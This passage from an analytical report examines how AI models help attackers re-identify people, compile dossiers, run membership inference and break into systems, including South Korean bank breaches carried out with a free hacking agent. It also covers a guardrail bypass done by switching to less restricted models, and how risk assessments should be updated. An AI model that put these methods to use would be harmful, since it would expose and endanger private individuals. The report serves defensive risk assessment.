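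In the newest results, models identified authors without any search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews of research papers. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier.

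The model can identify people whose writing was probably in its training data. It identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. It scored zero on reviews by researchers whose names it did not recognise. Anonymity is therefore much weaker for people who publish a lot, though people who seldom write in public still have some protection from this method.

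Wrong identifications can also do harm, if an attacker harasses the person named, so a privacy assessment that counts only correct ones would leave out some of the people at risk. Earlier trials suggested that beginners are bad at spotting a model's mistakes, but in re-identification the model's stated confidence can help them. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. In Wen and Li's test, keeping only high-confidence answers raised the precision of six set-ups from 18–45% to 89–97%. But filtering by confidence does not work equally well for every model. Only 44% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "high" were right, compared with 97% of those it marked "very high".

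### Collecting personal details

An attacker who already knows a person's name may also want other details about them. Language models were good at inferring some of these by 2024. Thees and colleagues cite a study from that year by Robin Staab and colleagues, in which models inferred facts such as location and income from short public texts with up to 85% accuracy. The models were about 240 times faster than human investigators and cost about a hundredth as much.

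Paleka and colleagues had an agent investigate volunteers using only publicly available online sources. It matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, at an eighteenth of the cost. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the agent cost $16, compared with nearly $300 for the investigators.

The agent also wrote long dossiers on roughly 140 people, at about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One dossier revealed an affair that the volunteer had believed was well hidden. The volunteers' median guess was that a dossier would take a person 30 hours to produce, but most people have little idea how long an investigation takes, so the comparison with professionals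 is better evidence.

### Finding out what a model was trained on

Attackers can also try to get personal information out of an AI model. A membership inference test estimates whether a particular record was in the model's training data. If a hospital had trained a model only on patients with one disease, a positive result would indicate that the person has that disease. Auditors use the same tests to look for copyrighted material or data that a company was supposed to delete.

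Specialists used to design these tests by hand, and often had to start again for each new kind of model. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026) had AI agents propose tests, program them and learn from the results, with a limit of 100 designs per setting. They scored the tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. On one language model and a set of scientific papers, the best existing test scored 0.547 and the agents' test scored 0.730. The agents did about as well when they started without the human design, so they were not just refining it.

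A test with a higher AUC may still expose few individuals. When Tran and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of records outside the training data, the agents' test caught 8.0% of the training records and the human-designed test caught 6.0%. On medical papers, the agents' test caught 10.7% and the human-designed test 5.3%. If an attacker applied the agents' medical-paper test to 10,000 records, 100 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 11 records and wrongly flag 99.

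The results for image models are even less informative. On those datasets, a simple classifier that did not use the model scored 0.80 and 0.94, better than the agents' best tests, because the training images looked different from the others. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this. They also supplied the code for running each model and examples with known answers, and checked the winning designs by hand. The agents did the inventive part of the specialists' work, but a beginner would still have struggled to set up the experiment.

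### Lower cost and lower skill

Cost and lack of skill hold back different attackers. A company that wanted to profile 10,000 people could always have hired skilled investigators, but at $300 per profile they would have cost $3 million. AI agents would do it for $160,000, or $16 per profile. A stalker with one target might have been able to afford $300, but the greater obstacles were not knowing how to investigate and having to explain himself to a professional who might refuse.

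The evidence that cost has fallen is stronger than the evidence that attackers need less expertise. Specialists built the systems tested in Thees et al., Lermen et al. and Paleka et al., and Thees et al. say that building one still takes some technical expertise. Lermen et al. add that their models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. At a low price per attempt, a specialist can now pursue far more people, but a novice may still be unable to get started.

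Other results do suggest that less skill is needed. Ko and colleagues' agents worked from plain-language instructions. Li also tried the interview attack with ordinary chat services and no programming, and reports similar success but gives no separate figures. Desai and colleagues' method requires only pasting a text and a question into a chat window, and the models rarely refused.

However, researchers wrote the instructions in every case. Unlike the biology and hacking trials, none of these studies compared novices with and without AI, so nobody has measured uplift for re-identification. That gap matters little for a method that consists of one question, but more for location data, where a novice would first need a working system. Most of the researchers have withheld their systems, but that may not protect people for long, since coding agents have already rebuilt withheld biology software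 from published descriptions.

An organisation applying the motivated intruder test can therefore no longer assume that only a specialist could match free text with public sources. For location data, it can still give some weight to the expertise required, but very little to the time and cost, which are also factors to consider under Recital 26.

### Testing on real people

Researchers need real people to measure re-identification properly, and the ways they avoid harming those people tend to distort the results. Lermen and colleagues used people who had linked their own accounts instead of trying to unmask truly pseudonymous forum users. They acknowledge that people who link their accounts are probably easier to identify than those who try to stay hidden. Thees and colleagues had their volunteers' consent but had to simulate the volunteers' movements.

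Paleka and colleagues' volunteers consented to being investigated, but the dossiers also described parents and former partners, who may not have known about it. Desai and colleagues had an ethics board's approval to use the confidential reviews. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, handled all the reviews and did not share them with the rest of the team.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the company released the interviews, and suggested taking them down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called removing details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills.

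At least three more attempts to identify interviewees followed. Lermen and colleagues defended theirs by noting that somebody had already carried out a similar attack. This is a weak justification, since by their own estimate they found 50% more people than Li had. None of the four teams published the names, which protects the interviewees but prevents readers from checking the matches. Li did send Anthropic a few examples to verify.

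## Recorded attacks by people with little skill

The main case so far of an apparently unskilled attacker using AI against live systems is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, which came to light on 30 September 2026.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Shinhan Bank lost the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89. Yegaram Savings Bank, a smaller lender, reported 40,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

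Reports give different totals, partly because the count kept rising and partly because reporters counted different things. On 5 October, Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, put the total at seven firms and more than 67,000 people, about 65,000 of them from Shinhan and Yegaram. Four days later, Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, counted at least nine banks, but it included any that local media had named as a target. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, affecting roughly 100,000 people, according to Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. This is the firmest figure, but it doesn't show that one attacker was behind all 16 incidents.

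CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, traced servers linked to the campaign and published its findings on 7 October. The attacker had left files on those servers open to anyone, including his conversations with AI models. In one conversation he asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong, southern China. CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably his own.

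The attacker's identity is uncertain. The user first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make him 19, as Lee points out. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expressed "moderate confidence" only that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, and that it could not confirm the link to the 26-year-old. Later accounts were less careful. The Washington Post wrote that the clues revealed "the work of an amateur", as quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026).

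The authorities had confirmed less than CrowdStrike inferred. On 8 October, police were still considering whether they were looking for an individual or an organised group. They had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of them used to hide the attacker's tracks. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had already said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and that people could now hack with AI "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Since the police did not yet know who the attacker was, the president's remark was probably a judgement about the tools and not a finding about the attacker. Police do not appear to have announced an arrest in the bank case since then.

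### Was the attacker unskilled?

Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team that investigated, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." He said the tools handled tasks that used to require specialist knowledge, such as finding weaknesses in a website.

The attacker was probably inexperienced, because several weak signs suggest it, but nobody has tested what he could do without AI. He asked a model where people sell stolen Korean data, which suggests that he was new to crime, though not necessarily to hacking. He left his own servers open, but skilled people also make careless mistakes. He let an agent do the technical work, but he may have been able to do it himself. The résumé, if genuine, suggests that he was skilled, since it describes a security researcher who had studied at a university of technology.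 If he invented it, it is no evidence of his age or training.

His choice of agent does not indicate how skilled he was, because attackers who are not amateurs use it too. According to Microsoft, a hacking group linked to China used it against hundreds of organisations around the world.

It is even harder to say what would have happened without AI. He might never have tried, or he might have copied an older attack program, as script kiddies did in the 1990s. Meyers says the affected systems had "no security and poor hygiene". Several of the break-ins went through supporting systems used by employees or loan brokers, not the core banking platforms. Older tools might have worked against some of these systems, at least for someone who knew how to use them.

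CrowdStrike's written report makes a narrower claim than Meyers made in interviews. In the passage Coker quotes, the report concludes that AI can help an attacker "conduct multiple intrusions within a short time span". This claim is about the speed and number of intrusions, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence about skill.

### One attacker before and after AI

A separate South Korean case comes closer to a comparison. On 26 October, police in Seoul said they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, private academies and golf courses. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group allegedly used AI against 60 of the organisations.

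The alleged ringleader, who is 32, had no degree in computing, but he wasn't a novice. From 2019 to 2022 he worked at a security company, where his job was to carry out mock attacks. He had studied arts and sports, and told investigators that he learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. The Korean daily Segye Ilbo nonetheless announced in its headline that "anyone can hack" had become reality (유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*).

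For most of the campaign he searched for weak websites with conventional tools, and he began to rely on AI agents at the end of August 2026. If he made all the break-ins without AI before then, his record looks like this:

| | Conventional tools | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to late August 2026 | 31 August to 13 October 2026 |
| Organisations breached | About 30 | 60 |
| Average per month | About 2.5 | About 41 |

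The rate rose about sixteenfold, though some of the increase may have other causes. The attacker had a year's more practice by the end. He may also have hit easier targets, since 박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* that he chose them indiscriminately once he used AI. The figures also come from the police, and no court has tested them. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain such a jump within weeks.

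Police said the case showed that AI was lowering the barrier to cybercrime, because an attack on this scale used to take a group of hackers. The suspect already had the training, so AI mainly replaced colleagues. Helping skilled attackers in this way can affect a risk estimate more than helping novices. In the earlier example, experts made 10 attempts a year and succeeded in 2. If AI let each expert make sixteen times as many attempts with the same success rate, they would succeed 32 times a year, compared with 12 when AI helped only novices. An assessment that assumes few people have the skill could therefore badly underestimate the number of attacks, even if it is right about the number of attackers.

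AI seems to have done little for his income. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and only one paid, giving them 300,000 won (about $230). An assessor who looked only at the money would underestimate the harm, because the campaign exposed millions of people, including children in some of the academies' records.

### Free agents

The agent used in both Korean cases was free. A Chinese security engineer had published it earlier in 2026, with a notice not to use it on live systems. The engineer withdrew the code on 8 October because of the misuse, but by then people had made hundreds of copies, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The withdrawal may slow a few newcomers, but it does not remove the copies.

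Model guardrails seem to have given limited protection in the bank case. The attacker had access to an American model that generally refuses illegal requests, and also used free Chinese ones. Meyers told the Post that the models are "interchangeable".

Another free AI agent provides better evidence of use by beginners. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes research by NorForge, a consulting firm that found criminals' control panels open to the internet and could see both the criminals' instructions to the agent and the results. Some instructions were only two words long and contained no technical knowledge, but the agent still sometimes succeeded.

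The attacks failed about 90% of the time. Sanabria rightly cites this as evidence against claims that AI can hack anything, but the attackers paid only $4.17 per target, or about $50 per successful break-in. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for attacks on about 240 targets, of which about 20 would succeed.

Sanabria argues that ordinary companies used to be fairly safe because there were far more easy targets than criminals to attack them. His example is the 2016 break-in at Uber. The two people responsible held more than 100,000 working logins but had used only two when they were arrested. Most of the other potential victims escaped because the attackers ran out of time. A small company that rates an attack as unlikely may be relying on attackers' limited time without knowing it. AI agents weaken that protection even if the number of criminals stays the same.

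### "Super-hackers" and weak security

Meyers told The Washington Post that "anyone can be a super-hacker now". He had earlier told Moon that poor security had "enabled the attack to be successful". These remarks are compatible only if a super-hacker is anyone who can break into a badly protected system, which would be a low standard, although the systems did belong to major banks.

The break-ins that NorForge studied fit the second remark better. Most of the flaws were kinds that developers can prevent fairly easily, and the agent's operators still failed against nine out of ten targets. So the incidents support a more modest claim than Meyers's slogan. A person with little skill can now cheaply find and exploit neglected systems, which many organisations have.

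RAND's re-test and the Zero Energy results support a stronger claim about what agents can do, but professionals ran both tests. Neither the tests nor these incidents include a beginner who used a public tool to defeat a well-defended organisation. Assessors of well-defended systems therefore have to infer that risk from the tests, whereas the incidents are direct evidence that unskilled attackers can succeed against untested systems on the internet.

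Meyers said that testing only a bank's central banking system leaves its other systems exposed. A risk assessment has a similar gap if it assumes that an attack takes an expert because the core system is hard to break into. That may be true of the core system, but an attacker may not need expertise to break into the one that a loan broker logs in to.

### What incidents cannot measure

Investigators learned about the attackers in the bank case and the NorForge study because those attackers left their own systems open. A careful attacker using the same agents would have left much less evidence, and investigators might have recorded an ordinary break-in with no sign of AI.

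This distorts the picture of who is attacking. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless attackers use AI, and investigators identify 2% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. Careless attackers would make up 20 of the 22 known cases, although they were only half of the total. If careless attackers are also more likely to be beginners, the public record exaggerates the share of attacks that beginners commit. (The figures are invented, but the direction of the error is not in much doubt.)

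Records of attacks can overstate the share carried out by beginners and still understate the number. Only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations in the Seoul case had reported a breach by the time police announced the arrests. Police began investigating in June because one company complained. If that company had not complained, the campaign might have remained unknown for longer.

Many of the people who interpret these cases have something to sell. CrowdStrike sells protection against the kinds of attacks it investigates. Jay Kaplan, chief executive of the security company Synack, used the bank breaches in a commentary for Fortune to argue that AI multiplies attackers' expertise while defenders lack talent (Kaplan (2026), in *NSA official turned founder*). They may still be right, and security companies often have evidence that nobody else can collect, but their commercial interest is a reason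 to trust CrowdStrike's written findings more than a slogan from an interview. Kaplan's word "multiplies" fits the trained suspect in Seoul better than a true beginner, because a beginner has little expertise to multiply.

Victims and officials also have interests that can bias their accounts of an attack. A bank that left a system untested, for example, has a reason to stress how advanced the attacker's tools were. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission told parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", which makes the regulator's account more credible.

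The most serious limit is the lack of a comparison group. Reports of breaches rarely include people who tried with AI and failed, or those who would have succeeded without it, so they can't show how often attackers succeed with AI or without it. NorForge's data are unusual because they include failures, but they cover only people who used an agent. Security experts told the Post that hardly any hacker now works without AI. If so, the use of AI in an attack is now weak evidence that the attack depended on it.

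The incidents are therefore more useful for disproving a strong claim than for measuring uplift. One well-documented case is enough to refute an assessment's claim that nobody without training could get into a certain kind of system. But three cases can't show whether such attacks are rare, because nobody knows how many attempts were made.

### Biology and re-identification

These cases are all break-ins, so they provide little evidence about the other two fields. The attacks by Aum Shinrikyo and the followers of Rajneesh happened decades before chatbots, so they can't show what AI adds. Researchers, rather than amateurs with a grudge, identified some of Anthropic's interviewees.

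Incidents in both fields would also be harder to see. A person who re-identifies somebody from released records doesn't have to break into a computer, so security teams have no intrusion to notice. The victim may find out only if the attacker uses the information, and may never learn where it came from. A beginner who fails at laboratory work may leave no trace outside the room, and police who discover a serious attempt have good reasons to keep the details secret.

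Even a complete record of successful biological attacks would be slow to show a change in risk. If novices make 10 attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of three years without a successful attack is about 97%. If AI raised the success rate tenfold, to 1%, that chance would still be about 74%. Several years without a successful attack would therefore be compatible with a large increase in risk, and an assessor who waited for an attack before revising the estimate would probably be too late.

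## When an assessment should be redone

Trials give earlier warning than attacks do, but their results are already old when researchers publish them. Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. METR counted four leading models that companies launched during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days.

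### How old the evidence is

For each study, the table shows the newest model that people could use for about half the study or longer. The release dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

| Study | Newest model | Results published | Age of the model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June 2025) | 18 February 2026 | 8 months |
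| Novices' biology tasks at a computer | Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | February 2026 | About 9 months |
| RAND's hacking trial | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 28 May 2026 | Nearly 10 months |
| RAND's re-test with an agent | Two models from February 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 4 months |

The figure for the computer tasks is generous. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and only 11% of participants used it, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

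The re-test was quicker because RAND did not have to recruit anyone. The models that later solved every challenge had already been public for more than three months when RAND reported that chatbots gave people little help with complete attacks.

By the UK AI Security Institute's two estimates, the length of hacking task that models can complete alone doubles every 8 months or every 4.7 months. Over ten months, it would grow 2.4-fold or 4.4-fold. An organisation that reads a trial on the day it appears and reviews its assessment a year later would be relying on evidence about models 22 months old, and task length would have grown about 7-fold or 26-fold in that time. These multiples describe agents working alone, so they do not measure uplift, but they show how far the evidence can fall behind.

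Reviewing every three months would cut the maximum age of the evidence from 22 months to 13, but no schedule can bring it below ten months while the assessor waits for trials that take ten months to appear. METR suggests that a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting participants as new models come out, might suit a period when decision-makers need constant evidence. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

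### Review dates and triggers

A fixed review date takes no account of changes between reviews, though it is easy to schedule and audit. An organisation that reviews its hacking assumptions every December could have relied on AISI's slower estimate for most of 2026, although AISI had replaced it by February and in April tested two models that beat both trends.

Organisations can instead review an assessment after an event such as a model release, but releases are too frequent for most organisations to respond to each one. Between 5 February and 23 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least seven major models, not counting smaller and premium versions, or on average at least one every 11 days.

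An assessor could instead redo an assessment only after models improve by a minimum amount. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5. An assessment might then be redone when any public model scores at least eight points higher than the strongest model used to produce its evidence. Active Site's participants started with o3, which scores 147.3. GPT-5.3 Codex, at 155.9, would have triggered a review on 5 February 2026, 13 days before the trial's results came out. The strongest model in RAND's trial was GPT-5, so GPT-5.5 would have triggered a review on 23 April, five weeks before publication.

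The choice of eight points is arbitrary, and the scores are uncertain by several points. The index also measures general ability, which may improve faster or slower than a model's ability to help with a particular attack. But with a rule like this, readers of both trials would have known that the evidence was becoming outdated, and checking a public score takes a few minutes.

Redoing an assessment only when a new model is released would miss improvements to existing models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got stronger results from a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had not been released as a new model. In one experiment, AISI also spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a model, which raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the processing the original needed.

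Incidents are also a reason to redo an assessment, although many go unreported and small organisations have nobody to keep track of the ones that are reported. RAND recommends that security analysts and AI developers build a widely accessible database of links between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. This would let a hospital or a small bank rely on other people's monitoring.

Scheduled reassessments and triggers work better together than separately. Anthropic says it publishes risk reports every three to six months, and that the current version of its safety policy also refines the rules for "off-cycle updates" on individual models. For an organisation with fewer staff, a yearly reassessment and a short list of triggers would probably be enough if a named person checks the list.

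### Repeating the same tasks

RAND's re-test shows why a fixed set of tasks is useful. RAND could reuse existing challenges and compare the results with those of people in the earlier trial. An organisation or government body with such a set could test each important new model and have results within days.

Comparisons over time require the tasks to stay the same, so AISI uses 70 of its 96 hacking tasks when it compares new models with old ones. But fixed tasks become too easy as models improve. AISI finds that when it removes its limit on how much text a model may process, success rates are now too high to calculate a time horizon. The same happens outside security. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. METR points out that replacing benchmarks frequently also reduces their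 cost advantage over trials.

A set of test tasks that has become too easy for measuring progress can still be enough for a risk assessor. Suppose a company rated an attack as unlikely because it takes an expert, and an AI agent now completes every task that represents the attack. The company does not need harder tasks to know that this reason no longer holds. If its assessment also relies on detecting intruders, the tests with active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues want would help.

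A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. The task may be beyond the model, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little computing power. An assessor who relies on such a failure should therefore repeat the test sooner than scheduled, preferably with a better agent.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and check that the model did not need even stricter ones.

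Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. Its trials with novices contributed to the decision. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

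Both companies required evidence that a model was safe. Most risk assessments instead assume that attackers lack expertise until somebody disproves it. An assessor could apply the companies' rule and stop relying on that assumption once the evidence no longer supports it, even if nobody has disproved it.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, which it had concluded only the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. An organisation that relied on such ratings to decide when to redo its risk assessment would have had no advance notice.

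The wording of a threshold also determines what an assessor can learn from it. The High threshold for biology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which is useful because it captures the total change since then. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If there are 1,000 attempts a year and everyone the model enables succeeds, that is the difference between one successful attack a decade and 1,000 a year.

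A model meets the High threshold for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A High rating is therefore a reason to reconsider the assumption that attackers lack expertise. But the threshold does not mention novices, so the rating does not establish how little skill a user would need.

Anthropic's policy went through four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Under version 3.0, the company commits to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.3 reworded the separate threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that threshold previously concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and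 it now concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is closer to the skill assumption because it concerns whether the model can replace expertise. It also looks harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing the best specialists at every stage. Describing a model only as "below Anthropic's threshold" doesn't identify which threshold or which version the assessor used.

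Outsiders can redo an assessment when a developer announces that a model has crossed one of its thresholds, but they should not take the lack of an announcement as evidence that the old assessment still holds. A developer sets thresholds to manage its own releases, and other companies may have comparable models and looser rules.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

For the worst attacks, assessors have few incidents to count, so some turn to forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how various advances in AI would change that probability. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's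 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger model safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA customers and orders | 0.4% |

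Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The Institute thinks models have probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

The 1.5% estimate should not be treated as the current risk. The experts gave a higher estimate for a model that passes a written test than for one that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus, although the second capability should be much more alarming. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts had not worked out exactly what a test score would mean in practice.

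A later survey gives another reason for doubt. Parry and colleagues questioned a different panel after o3 had passed the test, and its median estimate for a similar disaster was still 0.3%. Perhaps the new panel was less worried to begin with, or people may react less to a real test result than they predict they will. The median also doesn't show how much the panel disagreed. The middle half of its answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

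The two panels did agree that widespread laboratory success would raise the risk about fourfold. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which half the participants completed the core laboratory tasks, the median risk estimate was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study, though the questions were not identical.

Assessors will not soon learn from events which estimates were right, because even if the risk of such an epidemic is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that none will occur in ten years.

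Forecasts like these can help an assessor choose triggers, since they record in advance which results experts would find alarming. They can also support a rough comparison of safeguards, but they are a poor basis for review dates. An organisation that scheduled its next review for the year experts expected models to pass the virology test would have been about five years late.

### What any attacker can obtain

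An assessor cannot know which model an attacker will use, but can assume that every attacker has access to the best open-weight model. That model's abilities are therefore the minimum help an attacker has. If it can do a task, guardrails on other companies' models do not make the task difficult. The actual risk may be higher, because attackers can also get around the guardrails on closed models.

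How far the floor lies below the best closed models depends on the test:

| Source | What it compared | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on those whose questions are private. Developers who trail the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known tests, an explanation the UK AI Security Institute suggests for a similar gap in its own report. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged the leading open-weight model of June 2026 to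 be "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

When a closed model first performs a worrying task, its guardrails give defenders time to prepare, which the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". For hacking, the most recent estimate of this buffer is roughly six to seven months. A cautious assessor might plan for four, since wasting some time on an early review is better than leaving an organisation exposed with a late one.

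By the time each of the large trials reported its results, open-weight models had caught up with the models it tested. On Epoch's index, an open-weight model released on 27 January 2026 scored higher than o3, the strongest model that Active Site's participants had at the start. Another, released on 20 April, scored higher than GPT-5, the strongest in RAND's trial. These are general scores, and the open-weight models may still have been worse at biology or hacking. But by the time people read the results, they could probably get the help described from a model that nobody could withdraw.

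AI assistance can also undermine a defence that seems unrelated to attackers' skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for a web browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that installs every update on the day it arrives would still have been exposed. Its assessment may have assumed that few people could write exploits that quickly.

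The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so some attackers would have to rent computing power from a company that might notice what they were doing. An attacker who wants to work privately on a home computer is limited to less capable models, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models.

### What to write down

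An assessor can only tell that an assumption has expired if the record shows what it depended on. "AI gives unskilled attackers little help" would have been a fair summary of RAND's trial, but nothing in that sentence can go out of date. A more useful record has five entries:

| Entry | What it should state | RAND's trial as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name or release date, and whether guardrails were on | Leading models released by August 2025, with guardrails |
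| Tools | What the model could do by itself | It gave advice, and a person carried out the attack |
| User | Training, and time available | Novices and technical people, up to eight hours |
| Task | What people had to do, and what they were given | Three attack chains on practice systems that nobody was defending |
| Evidence | Type, size and dates | Randomised trial of 157 people, September 2025 to January 2026 |

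By April 2026, two of these entries no longer described what an attacker could obtain, because newer models were on sale and could carry out the attack themselves. An assessor with this record would have had reason to doubt the conclusion before RAND published its re-test.

The model entry should identify the exact version where possible, since AISI's results changed between two versions with the same name. The tools entry should include the processing budget. AISI allows a model up to 40 times as much text on a simulated network as on a single task, and a failure at the lower limit is weak evidence that an attacker with the higher limit would also fail. "Novice" is too vague for the user entry, because the trials recruited people with such different backgrounds.

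Assessors are most likely to claim too much in the task entry. Active Site's results, for example, cannot support an assumption about people who have no laboratory or materials. Assessors should also note which parts of the real attack the evidence does not cover and why they still think those parts are difficult.

Finally, the evidence entry should specify a result that would overturn the assumption. For RAND's trial, one sensible condition would be that an open-weight model matches the strongest model the participants used. According to Epoch's index, a model had already met this condition five weeks before the trial came out on 28 May 2026.

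## Safeguards that do not depend on the attacker's ignorance

An organisation that can no longer count on attackers lacking skill needs safeguards that also work against skilled ones. Cryptographers have long designed for skilled attackers. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

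More generally, Petitcolas argues that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Scarce expertise is a poor safeguard by this standard because nobody can take know-how back once a downloadable model supplies it, whereas a leaked key can be replaced.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to be safe enough that publishing how it works would do no harm, though it does not require publication. Engineers can apply this directly to computers, and statisticians can apply it to published data because they choose what to release. The principle is harder to apply in biology because nobody designed the human body or can change it the way an engineer replaces a compromised key. Defenders there have to control what an attacker needs besides knowledge, or limit the harm an attack does.

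### Adding noise to published statistics

For decades the US Census Bureau relied partly on secrecy. From 1990 it altered some records before publishing statistics, for example by swapping an unusual household with one in a nearby area. Publishing the details would have weakened the protection, so researchers could not tell how much the changes distorted their results, according to *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2026). In 2003 two computer scientists proved that anyone with enough statistics from a database can reconstruct the records behind them. By 2010 the bureau's leaders were worried about their data, but they kept relying on "swapping and public ignorance".

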